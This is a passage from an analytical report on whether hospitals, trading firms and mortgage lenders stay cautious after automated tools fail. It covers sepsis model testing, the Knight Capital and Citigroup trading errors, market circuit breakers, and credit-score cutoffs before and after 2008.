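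This evidence can't show whether the 2021 failure made hospitals test more, because nobody had asked them the same question before the failure. If 63% of hospitals were already testing most of their models in 2020, the failure had no visible effect by 2023, but if the share was only 30%, testing rose substantially. Dated records of each hospital's tests, which Epic or the hospitals may hold, could provide better evidence.

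The survey answers are also imprecise. A hospital's chief information officer usually fills in the survey, and "evaluated" could mean a full study or a glance at a vendor's report. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy. The group of hospitals that responded also changed from year to year. Differences between hospitals are more informative than the overall rate of testing. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that got theirs from their records vendor. The sepsis model comes from a vendor, so the hospitals using it may test less than the averages suggest.

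*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the newest survey results, from 2025, which include adoption rates but no evaluation rates. In that survey, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, 77% used generative AI, and 57% had predictive AI built into their health records. ONC's 2024 figure for built-in predictive AI was 71%, but the difference doesn't show that hospitals were dropping their models. ONC left out hospitals that answered "don't know", Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users, and the questions had also changed.

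### Ten years of drug-order tests

A longer record exists for another kind of decision support, the warning that appears when a doctor orders a dangerous drug or dose. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals, runs a simulated test of these warnings that, unlike a survey, measures what the system does. Hospital staff enter harmful orders for made-up patients and record which ones the software catches.

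Classen, Holmgren and colleagues analyzed results from more than 2,300 hospitals in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (2020). The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Scores on basic checks, such as allergy warnings, rose from about 70% to 86%. Scores on more advanced checks, such as whether a dose is safe for a patient with weak kidneys, rose from about 30% to 46%.

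Over a decade, the share of dangerous orders that drew no proper warning fell by a quarter, from 46% to 34%. The improvement lasted, which is evidence against the idea that caution simply fades. But it was gradual and did not follow one notorious failure, so it is weak evidence of how hospitals respond to such failures. It also happened while an outside party tested hospitals repeatedly, which is closer to a built-in check than to a lesson that hospitals remembered unaided. Hospitals chose whether to take part, and those that did may have cared more about safety than others.

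A hospital could get a high score by warning about nearly all orders, which would catch every dangerous one, but its doctors would soon click past the warnings. Hospitals therefore need to know how often staff override alerts as well as how often the software produces them.

### Mammography software and the money behind it

Payment can keep a tool in use after a bad result, as happened with computer-aided detection in mammography. The software marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved the first such system in 1998, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, began paying extra for its use a few years later.

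Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 screening centers from 1998 to 2002. At the seven that adopted computer-aided detection software, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The cancer detection rate hardly changed. Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no benefit in a much larger study of digital mammograms.

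Use of the software stayed high anyway. Keen and colleagues (2018) found that about nine in ten digital mammography centers had it in both 2008 and 2016. A center that dropped it would have lost the extra payment, roughly $7 per screening from Medicare, and might have feared being sued for missing a cancer that the software could have marked. Radiologists could ignore the marks, so they had little reason to oppose it. Some may also have believed that newer versions worked better than the ones Fenton and colleagues had studied.

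In 2017 Medicare included the payment for the software in the general mammogram fee, so a center now earns the same with or without it. If money was the main reason centers kept the software, use should have fallen afterward, but Keen and colleagues' data end just before the change.

Hospitals have a related incentive to keep a sepsis alert. Federal agencies judge them on how they handle sepsis, and an alert shows that they are making an effort, whether or not it helps patients. This resembles the rules for show that Meyer and Rowan described. But a hospital may also keep a weak alert because it believes a weak warning is better than none.

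### What federal rules require

US rules put more duties on the companies that make decision-support software than on the hospitals that use it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In 2022 the FDA published guidance that listed a sepsis alarm as an example of software that is a device. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and eased its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation.

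A tool regulated as a medical device has not necessarily been tested rigorously. MedCity News reported in 2021 that most decision support tools were in a class whose manufacturers only had to show that a product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA review also cannot establish how a model will perform on a particular hospital's patients, and the nine-hospital study showed that performance can vary a great deal between hospitals.

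A second set of rules concerns transparency. In January 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule requiring developers of certified health record software to give users information for judging predictive tools, including how the developer trained and tested them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* notes that President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI. That did not repeal the rule, which rests on separate legislation, but in December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

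The sepsis model is a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. Epic said in 2021 that hospital administrators could already see the model's full formula and accuracy figures. The problem came to light only when researchers compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes, which the transparency rule does not require hospitals to do. Disclosure would most help hospitals that have someone who can use the information, and those hospitals already test more.

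The closest thing to a standard for hospitals themselves is a private certification for the responsible use of AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, launched it in June 2026, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The certification is voluntary, so hospitals that already test their tools will probably seek it before independent hospitals do. Fewer than half of independent hospitals tested most of their models in 2024.

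## Whether mandatory controls hold in algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading, in which software decides when and how to place orders, is a good test of whether lessons last once they are built into rules and software. US rules leave hospitals largely free to decide whether to test a sepsis model, but since 2011 brokers who use trading software have had to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. Exchanges also halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

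Controls run by exchanges have a different track record from controls run by trading firms. An exchange runs a trading halt, which applies to every firm, including those that see no need for it. Pre-trade controls are automatic limits that block or pause an order before it reaches the market, and they are run by the firm sending the order. Regulators can require these controls, but the firm has to build them, choose the limits and notice when the limits no longer make sense.

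### Halting the whole market

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6%. Official investigators blamed the crash partly on automated selling. The next year the industry adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all trading in US stocks after a steep fall. According to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*, a blog post by the US stock exchange IEX, the circuit breakers halted the market in October 1997 and then not again until 2020.

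Under the current triggers, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The market-wide circuit breaker went untriggered for more than 22 years, long enough to decay if controls decay when nothing goes wrong. Fear of COVID-19 then triggered it four times in eight trading days, on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that all the stocks and funds, more than 9,000 of them, halted on time.

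Regular testing probably helped. The industry holds a test four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, before anyone had needed it.

The one step that depended on people was slower. CME, the exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, manually stopped futures trading after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during these delays.

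There is better evidence that the halts ran than that they helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they calmed the market without doing harm, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. A study by the exchanges' global trade group also found that prices became more stable and informative, according to Investment Executive, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But prices might have settled anyway, and nobody can observe the same days without a halt. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The working group was also judging a system that its own participants ran and used, since it consisted of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading firms.

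### Price bands for single stocks

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US markets fell more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered. Investigators again found that automated selling had contributed. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, the main safeguard introduced after the 1987 crash.

The exchanges began testing pauses for individual stocks that June. In May 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, approved a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. The replacement prevents trades outside a price band set around each stock.

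Suppose a stock has traded at an average of $50 over the last five minutes and its band is 5%. Exchanges will not execute a trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If a faulty algorithm's selling pushes the price down to $47.50 and it stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. This gives people time to find the fault or decide that the stock really is worth less.

The band moves with the average, so if the average drifts down to $48, the band becomes $45.60 to $50.40. A price band therefore stops a sudden drop but lets a gradual one through, even if the stock loses far more than 5% in total.

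The bands took effect in April 2013. Their first big test came on August 24, 2015, when worries about China's economy drove prices down at the start of trading. The bands triggered 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that about 85% of the halts involved exchange-traded funds, which hold many securities but trade like a single stock.

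One safeguard had helped to trigger another. Other protections against a sell-off kept nearly half of the securities in these funds from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Without current prices for those securities, traders had trouble valuing the funds, and some funds sold for much less than their holdings were worth. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that exchanges made matters worse by responding inconsistently, and later agreed to handle halts in the same way.

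The exchanges and the SEC kept the bands and revised them. The bands were a pilot program that would have expired unless renewed, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) lists six extensions and 14 amendments in six years. That order made the bands permanent, added a periodic review, and approved a change to their width. Until then, according to the SEC, the bands had been twice as wide during the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the day, so the stock in the example could have fallen to $45 at the opening. The exchanges ended the double width for some stocks in February 2020, two weeks before the first market-wide halt.

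Each crash exposed a gap in the rules, and the rule that filled it is still in force. This is some of the best evidence that a visible failure can lead to lasting change, but the change was in what the exchanges' systems allow and does not mean that traders became more careful.

### What a broker must check

A price band limits how far a price can move, but a firm can ruin itself without moving prices that far. For example, a faulty algorithm could buy billions of dollars' worth of shares in many stocks while every price stayed inside its band.

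The Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, is meant to stop erroneous orders at the broker. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, but the crash did not prompt it, because the SEC had proposed it that January. The SEC was worried about "naked access," in which a broker let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any check. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

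Under the rule, a broker needs controls that are "reasonably designed" to block an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the broker past a preset capital limit;
- its price or size looks wrong, or it seems to duplicate another order;
- it would break a regulation that applies before an order is entered, or involves a security that the broker or customer may not trade.

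With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's assurances. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The limits in this rule are built-in checks, but the annual review and certificate depend on people asking the right questions. The SEC did not specify the limits or where in a firm's systems they should go, so a firm can comply in good faith and still leave a gap in its controls.

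### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed stocks. One of its systems was a router that took a customer's "parent" order and split it into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces how that router lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where other software could still activate it.
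- In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded. Without that count, Power Peg would not know when to stop. Nobody retested it.
- In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a program at the New York Stock Exchange. To switch on the new code, it reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
- From July 27 it installed the code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No procedure required a second person to look, and nobody did.
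- At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg. For each parent order it kept sending child orders, however many shares it had already bought or sold.

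Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

In 45 minutes, a fault at Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

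### The rule was already in force

When its trading system failed, Knight had been required to comply with the Market Access Rule for more than a year. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. If the $6.65 billion of positions built up evenly, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

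Knight relied on a screen that displayed its positions, and senior staff noticed the problem there soon after the market opened. But the screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The firm checked orders for errors before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out.

Knight's compliance reviews missed this because they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Before the rule took effect, staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that Knight complied. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that he believed the firm was complying.

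Knight had also had a recent warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend and then mistakenly used the test data to quote prices on Monday morning. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticized it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Knight learned from its own failure, but too narrowly to prevent a second one with a different cause, which is close to what Cyert and March would predict of managers who look for a remedy near the problem.

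The firm that failed to check suffered most of the damage, so weak incentives do not explain the gap well. By the break-even rule, a second technician's check that cost $100 and caught 95% of errors would have been worthwhile even if only about one installation in four million threatened a loss this large. Knight's managers evidently did not know they were taking the risk.

In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Knight also had to hire an outside consultant to review its software development and controls. The SEC acted only after the failure, so for the first year nobody outside Knight seems to have made it fix the gap in its controls.

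### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Nearly ten years later, Citigroup made a mistake that a single limit would have stopped. On May 2, 2022, a trader at its London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollar value. This created a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets.

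The trader checked the size of the order before sending it, but a data feed had failed and the software had replaced the index price with −1. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, the expected figure for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which were warnings a trader could dismiss. In the hierarchy of controls, a hard block is an engineering control and a soft block is closer to an administrative one. The basket triggered 711 messages in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, reports that 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click. The warning about the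 basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and, because of the failed data feed, did not include the value.

A second window then gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
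| The trading algorithm's system rejected others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The same system suspended others during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still active when the trader canceled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only 0.3% of the basket, but that was still 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. An index of European shares fell about 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

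Most of the containment came from software. The hard blocks alone removed more than half of the basket, while the 646 soft warnings removed none of it. This is a rare case in which strong and weak controls were applied to the same error at the same time.

The figure of 0.3% still overstates how much the controls helped. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, and the trader canceled the orders after 14 minutes. In that time, at an even pace and with no suspensions, it would have sold nearly $6 billion of the $189 billion it had received. So the suspensions may have cut sales by about three-quarters, but the slow schedule and the quick cancellation reduced them more.

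The trader canceled after happening to look at a risk report at 9:07 and seeing a large and growing negative position where there should have been a positive one. No monitoring team had prompted the cancellation. The staff who normally watched such orders were on leave. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about very large orders but did not escalate them, and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team, whose software filtered out nearly all the alerts, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had canceled and followed up four hours later.

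### Limits that nobody installed or reset

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, most recently set at $4 billion. According to the FCA, this block would have canceled the whole $444 billion basket. The bank introduced it nine months after Knight's disaster and may have been learning from it, though the timing may also be a coincidence. It did not extend the block to London until nine years later, 11 days after the failure there.

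Knight had a similar gap, which suggests that a firm can know how to prevent an error without protecting every desk that could make it. One of its trading groups automatically shut down some strategies when losses passed a limit, but the router had no such control.

A second control had weakened. One of Citigroup's systems suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made large price movements normal. The change was sensible, but nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next 26 months. On the day of the error, the system suspended only eight orders. Four days later the bank reset the threshold to 5%.

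A built-in check can weaken this way while it keeps running. Someone at the bank loosened a limit for a good reason, and nothing required anyone to check whether the reason still held. This could happen without anyone forgetting a failure or growing careless about orders. The exchanges' price bands were better protected because they ran for six years as a pilot that would have lapsed without a new decision.

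### Four years of findings

The PRA had been raising concerns about Citigroup's controls since 2018, years before the error, and in November 2020 it specifically criticized the lack of preventive controls such as pre-trade checks. In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders in its European business were right to dismiss soft blocks. Another audit that November tested 31 controls in the London desk's global business. Only three were automated, and the auditors rated 61% of the 31 effective.

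There had been earlier incidents too:

- In May 2018 the bank bought 2 million shares for a client without making the matching sale in time, and lost $2.7 million.
- In November 2020 a trader on the same type of desk closed a warning window and sent out a basket with the wrong price limits. The trader said that this window appeared often because of problems with market data.
- In May 2021 the bank's software sent more than a million orders for one stock. Staff had asked to switch off some checks that duplicated others, and a bug switched off further checks that were still needed. An exchange noticed the flood of orders first.

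The second incident involved the same pop-up window that failed in 2022. Traders had learned to click past it for the same reason doctors learn to dismiss sepsis alerts. Citigroup lost only a small amount and corrected the software change that had caused the loss, much as Knight had corrected its test data.

Traders in another part of the business changed a limit on the size of automatic price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes loosened the control by raising the limit, but the approval rule had clearly stopped working.

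In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, almost £62 million in total. Both fines were 30% lower because the firm agreed to settle. The FCA had already fined it £12.6 million in 2022 for gaps in its surveillance for market abuse. In the firm's favor, the PRA found that the firm had fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff identified between 2018 and 2022, and had kept the regulator informed.

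Several of the reviews at Citigroup were accurate, though critics of auditing such as Power might expect them to have been empty rituals. The auditors found real weaknesses, including the unmonitored soft blocks, nearly two years before they mattered. But nothing forced the bank to either act on a finding by a certain date or stop trading.

### What supervisors found at other firms

Knight and Citigroup may be worse than typical firms. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered a broader group of ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money.

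All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's servers, a kind of control that Knight's router lacked. Firms tested new algorithms with small trades first. The FCA also found that the firms understood the rules better and assessed themselves more thoroughly than at its previous review in 2018.

The weaknesses were mostly in the policies, testing and oversight around the controls. Some firms had outdated policies or had not made clear who was responsible for a limit. Some tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. At others, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms or the controls well enough to challenge the traders. Afterward the FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two firms, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*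 (2025).

These findings are encouraging, but the sample was only ten firms, and firms that risk their own money have more reason to install good limits than firms that mainly handle clients' orders. The FCA based its review on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Knight's documents were incomplete, so a careful reader might have caught its problem, but a firm with excellent documents could have the same gap in its controls. Unclear responsibility for a limit may seem minor until the limit needs resetting, as one did at Citigroup.

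### Contained damage or compliance on paper

The automatic limits support the view that mandatory controls work, and that errors like these would spread through the market without them. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of mistaken orders, and the market-wide halts ran on time after two decades without use. Much of the reviewing suggests instead that firms do what is needed to satisfy a regulator and leave the real gaps open, since neither Knight's annual certificate nor Citigroup's approval rule stopped any errors.

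The weak point of the SEC's rule is that people have to decide where an error could occur, put a limit there and choose a number. Software then enforces the limit, but only people can notice that one is missing. The exchanges face the same problem, since they did not foresee the trouble with funds in 2015. But they all use one set of price bands under a public plan, and thousands of firms see the results when it goes wrong. A bank, by contrast, has many desks and systems, and outsiders learn about a missing limit only after an accident.

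It is harder to tell whether mistaken orders have become rarer. In 2010 the SEC wrote that trading errors happened "with some regularity". Enforcement cases since then don't show how often they happen, because regulators do not write notices about orders that a limit rejected. Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, from a potentially far larger error, but two cases are too few to show a trend. The errors were also of different kinds. Knight's software multiplied correct orders at full speed, while Citigroup's carried out a mistaken order slowly.

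Brokers' logs would be much more informative. A regulator could ask firms how many orders each limit blocked, how many of those were real mistakes, and how many mistakes got through, all per million orders sent. It could also require every broker to send a standard set of absurd orders through a copy of its systems each year, similar to Leapfrog's simulated test for hospitals. A desk with no limit on basket size would fail. Circuit breakers already undergo similar tests.

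### Trading firms kept automating

The industry kept using algorithms after these failures. In 2010 the SEC already described high-speed automated trading as typical of the market, and in 2025 the FCA called algorithmic trading firms a major source of liquidity (people ready to buy and sell) in many of the most active markets. Citigroup changed its limits but kept its software, and Knight merged in 2013 with Getco, a firm known for high-speed electronic trading.

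This is weak evidence against the prediction that organizations abandon a tool after a visible failure. A broker whose competitors trade in thousandths of a second cannot go back to placing orders by hand, even if it has lost faith in its software. Dropping the software might not have prevented either accident, because both began with human error. A technician missed a server in one, and a trader used the wrong box in the other.

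The rules may also have made it easier to keep automating. The NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*, written after the 2015 halts, counted the Market Access Rule and the price bands as progress while asking for further changes. Regulators who can point to a new control have less reason to restrict the technology. Firms that feel protected by a limit may also trade faster or in larger amounts, as drivers with ignition interlocks seem to have driven more. If so, the largest possible accident could grow even as each order became safer.

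## Whether lenders stay cautious about credit scores and ratings

Before 2008, many US mortgage lenders treated a credit score of 620 as a dividing line and looked less closely at borrowers just above it. After house prices fell and millions of borrowers defaulted, lenders kept relying on scores but demanded higher ones, and mortgage borrowers' scores were still high in 2026. Investors also kept relying on credit ratings, even after Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules.

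### How a score becomes a decision

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, usually within the next two years. The best-known US score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850. A formula calculates it from a person's credit report, which covers things like late payments, balances and the age of accounts. The report leaves out income, so the score doesn't measure whether someone can afford a particular loan.

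A lender turns the score into a decision by choosing a cutoff. Suppose that at a score of 620, ten borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and that each additional 40 points doubles those odds. The lender earns $6,000 from a borrower who repays. The table gives its average profit per loan for two possible losses from a default:

| Score | Share who default | Profit if a default costs $60,000 | Profit if a default costs $120,000 |
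|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 16.7% | −$5,000 | −$15,000 |
| 620 | 9.1% | $0 | −$5,455 |
| 660 | 4.8% | $2,857 | $0 |
| 740 | 1.2% | $5,185 | $4,444 |

When a default costs $60,000, the lender breaks even at a credit score of 620. If house prices fall and a default costs twice as much, the right cutoff rises to 660, even though the score predicts defaults as well as before. The cutoff would also rise to 660 if a default still cost $60,000 but the odds of repayment at every score were half what the lender had thought. Lenders may therefore raise the cutoff because they trust scores less or because defaults have become more expensive, and the cutoff alone isn't enough to tell which.

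A credit rating is a letter grade, from AAA downward, that an agency such as Moody's or S&P gives to a bond or the organization that issued it. Analysts use models, but a committee decides the grade, and the issuer usually pays for the rating. A lender can check credit scores against what thousands of borrowers later did, but AAA bonds should almost never default, so it can take years to find out that an agency has been too generous. Agencies used borrowers' credit scores in rating mortgage-backed bonds, so a mistake about what a score meant could carry over into the rating.

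### Less checking above 620

Lenders often sell their loans in bundles to investors, which is called securitization. A lender that sells a loan loses less if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to investigate the borrower. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) looked for this effect in subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit.

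Keys and colleagues compared loans with credit scores just above and just below 620, because investors were more willing to buy loans above that line. They focused on low-documentation loans, for which lenders did not fully verify income and assets. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are nearly identical on paper, so they should default at nearly the same rate. About twice as many securitized loans had scores just above the line as just below it, and the loans above it defaulted around 10% to 25% more often.

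The borrowers with slightly better scores turned out to be worse risks. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had collected less "soft" information about them, such as their job security, which investors did not receive. Keys and colleagues also tested whether investors had picked different kinds of loans on each side of the score cutoff, and found that they had not.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, dispute the role of securitization and trace the cutoff to guidelines written for lenders, not investors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, published research in the 1990s in which borrowers with credit scores below 620 accounted for about half of defaults, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. Lenders therefore had reason to examine those borrowers more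 carefully, whether or not they planned to sell the loans. Bubb and Kaufman found that lenders changed their screening at such cutoffs even where the chance of securitization stayed the same.

Keys and colleagues replied that their critics had wrongly pooled loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to Bubb and Kaufman (2011). In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then used data on both prime and subprime loans and again found that securitization affected the screening of low-documentation subprime borrowers.

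The dispute matters more for deciding whether to regulate securitization than for judging trust in scores, because both sides believe that lenders investigated borrowers less thoroughly above the cutoff. This resembles automation complacency, except that lenders took less care because a borrower had passed a threshold, not because the score had a long record of being right.

### A model fitted to more careful lenders

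A model that predicts defaults can become badly inaccurate when loan officers check applicants less, even if its formula stays the same. Suppose half of the applicants with a certain score have secure jobs and default 4% of the time, while the other half have insecure jobs and default 16% of the time. If loan officers ask about jobs and reject everyone whose job is insecure, 4% of the borrowers default, and a model fitted to those loans predicts 4%. If the officers then stop asking and lend to both groups, the default rate rises to 10%, but the model still predicts 4% because the borrowers' scores are the same as before.

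In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied securitized subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. They found that as securitization grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the information investors could see. The credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained less than a tenth of the variation in interest rates in the late 1990s, but nearly half by 2006. A model fitted to the years with little securitization predicted too few defaults in later years, especially among borrowers for whom the information investors couldn't see mattered most.

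A model that An and colleagues (2012) fitted to subprime loans from 2003 underpredicted defaults on loans from 2006 by roughly 40%. Careless screening probably explains only part of this error. Much of it came from the fall in house prices, which few analysts had expected, and default models have also failed in a period with almost no private securitization.

This failure was harder to learn from than an invented court case because the score ranked people by their credit history, roughly as its designers intended. Lenders and investors went wrong by relying on it instead of checking whether borrowers could pay. The appropriate remedy was to keep the score and bring back those checks.

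### Minimum scores after the crisis

Lenders both checked borrowers more and used credit scores more. In December 2009 Fannie Mae raised its minimum score from 580 to 620. Since January 2014, a federal rule has required mortgage lenders to verify a borrower's income or assets and make a good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay. The rule is close to a built-in check, because borrowers can bring legal claims against a lender that ignores it.

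According to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), mortgage lenders tightened their standards between 2006 and 2013 on four measures: credit scores, debt relative to income, loan size relative to the house's value, and the share of loans with little or no proof of income. Standards have stayed tight overall since. The average credit score of new mortgage borrowers reached a record 742 in 2024.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a longer quarterly series, based on a different score from the credit bureau Equifax. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the housing blog Calculated Risk (2022), and the one for 2025 from MortgagePoint's *Consumer Delinquencies at Highest Level in Nearly a Decade* (2026):

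| Period | Median score on new mortgages |
|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Roughly 710 |
| 2018 | About 760 |
| First quarter of 2021 | 788 (record) |
| First quarter of 2022 | 776 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 775 |

The peak in 2021 exaggerates how strict lenders had become, because interest rates had fallen and people with excellent credit rushed to refinance. The New York Fed reports that new mortgages neared $1.2 trillion in the last quarter of 2020, the most in any quarter since its series began in 2000, and that lending to borrowers with the highest scores rose sharply. Americans' average FICO score also rose from 686 in 2009 to 717 in 2024, so a lender that never changed its standards would still have seen higher scores.

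The series has a break in 2026 because Equifax is phasing out the old score and the New York Fed switched to VantageScore 4.0, a competitor of FICO (Haughwout, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology Update*). Levels before and after the switch are not comparable, but changes within 2026 are. Mortgage credit quality was unchanged in the second quarter (New York Fed, 2026, *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit*) and slipped in the third (McBride, 2026, *Q3 NY Fed Report*), when the 25th-percentile score on new loans fell by six points and the 10th-percentile score by three. Even so, lenders made almost no mortgages to people with scores under 620.

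Pew reports that borrowers with pristine credit histories now take on more debt relative to their income than ever before. Lenders have thus stayed cautious about low scores but become less strict about debt relative to income, which credit scores don't measure. Car lenders seem less strict about scores, since the median score on new car loans fell by seven points in the second quarter of 2026.

Mortgage lenders relied on credit scores even more after a failure that came partly from relying on them too much. This is the opposite of algorithm aversion, but it can still be sensible, because the income a lender now puts into its calculation is much more likely to be real.

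### Caution or the credit cycle

Lenders also tighten their standards in every downturn, whatever they think of credit scores. In April 2020, as the pandemic threatened jobs, JPMorgan Chase began requiring a score of at least 700 and a 20% down payment from most new mortgage borrowers. Credit scores had not visibly failed that spring, but the bank was worried about the economy. As the example with the two losses shows, that worry alone can lead a lender to raise its cutoff.

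Even a manager who fully trusted credit scores would also have financial and regulatory reasons to prefer borrowers with high ones. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began charging higher fees on loans to borrowers with lower scores in 2008. After the crisis, they also made lenders buy back many loans that broke their guidelines, and some lenders set minimum scores above what the guidelines required to avoid this. Since 2020, a federal rule has set higher capital requirements for the two companies on loans to borrowers with lower scores.

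The credit cycle does not fully explain lenders' caution, though. US house prices rose by nearly a fifth in 2021, and lenders had lowered their standards during a similar boom before 2007. This time borrowers' median credit scores stayed far above their earlier level, and were still that high in 2025. Loans without proof of income did not return to anywhere near their former scale, and the market for private subprime securities never recovered.

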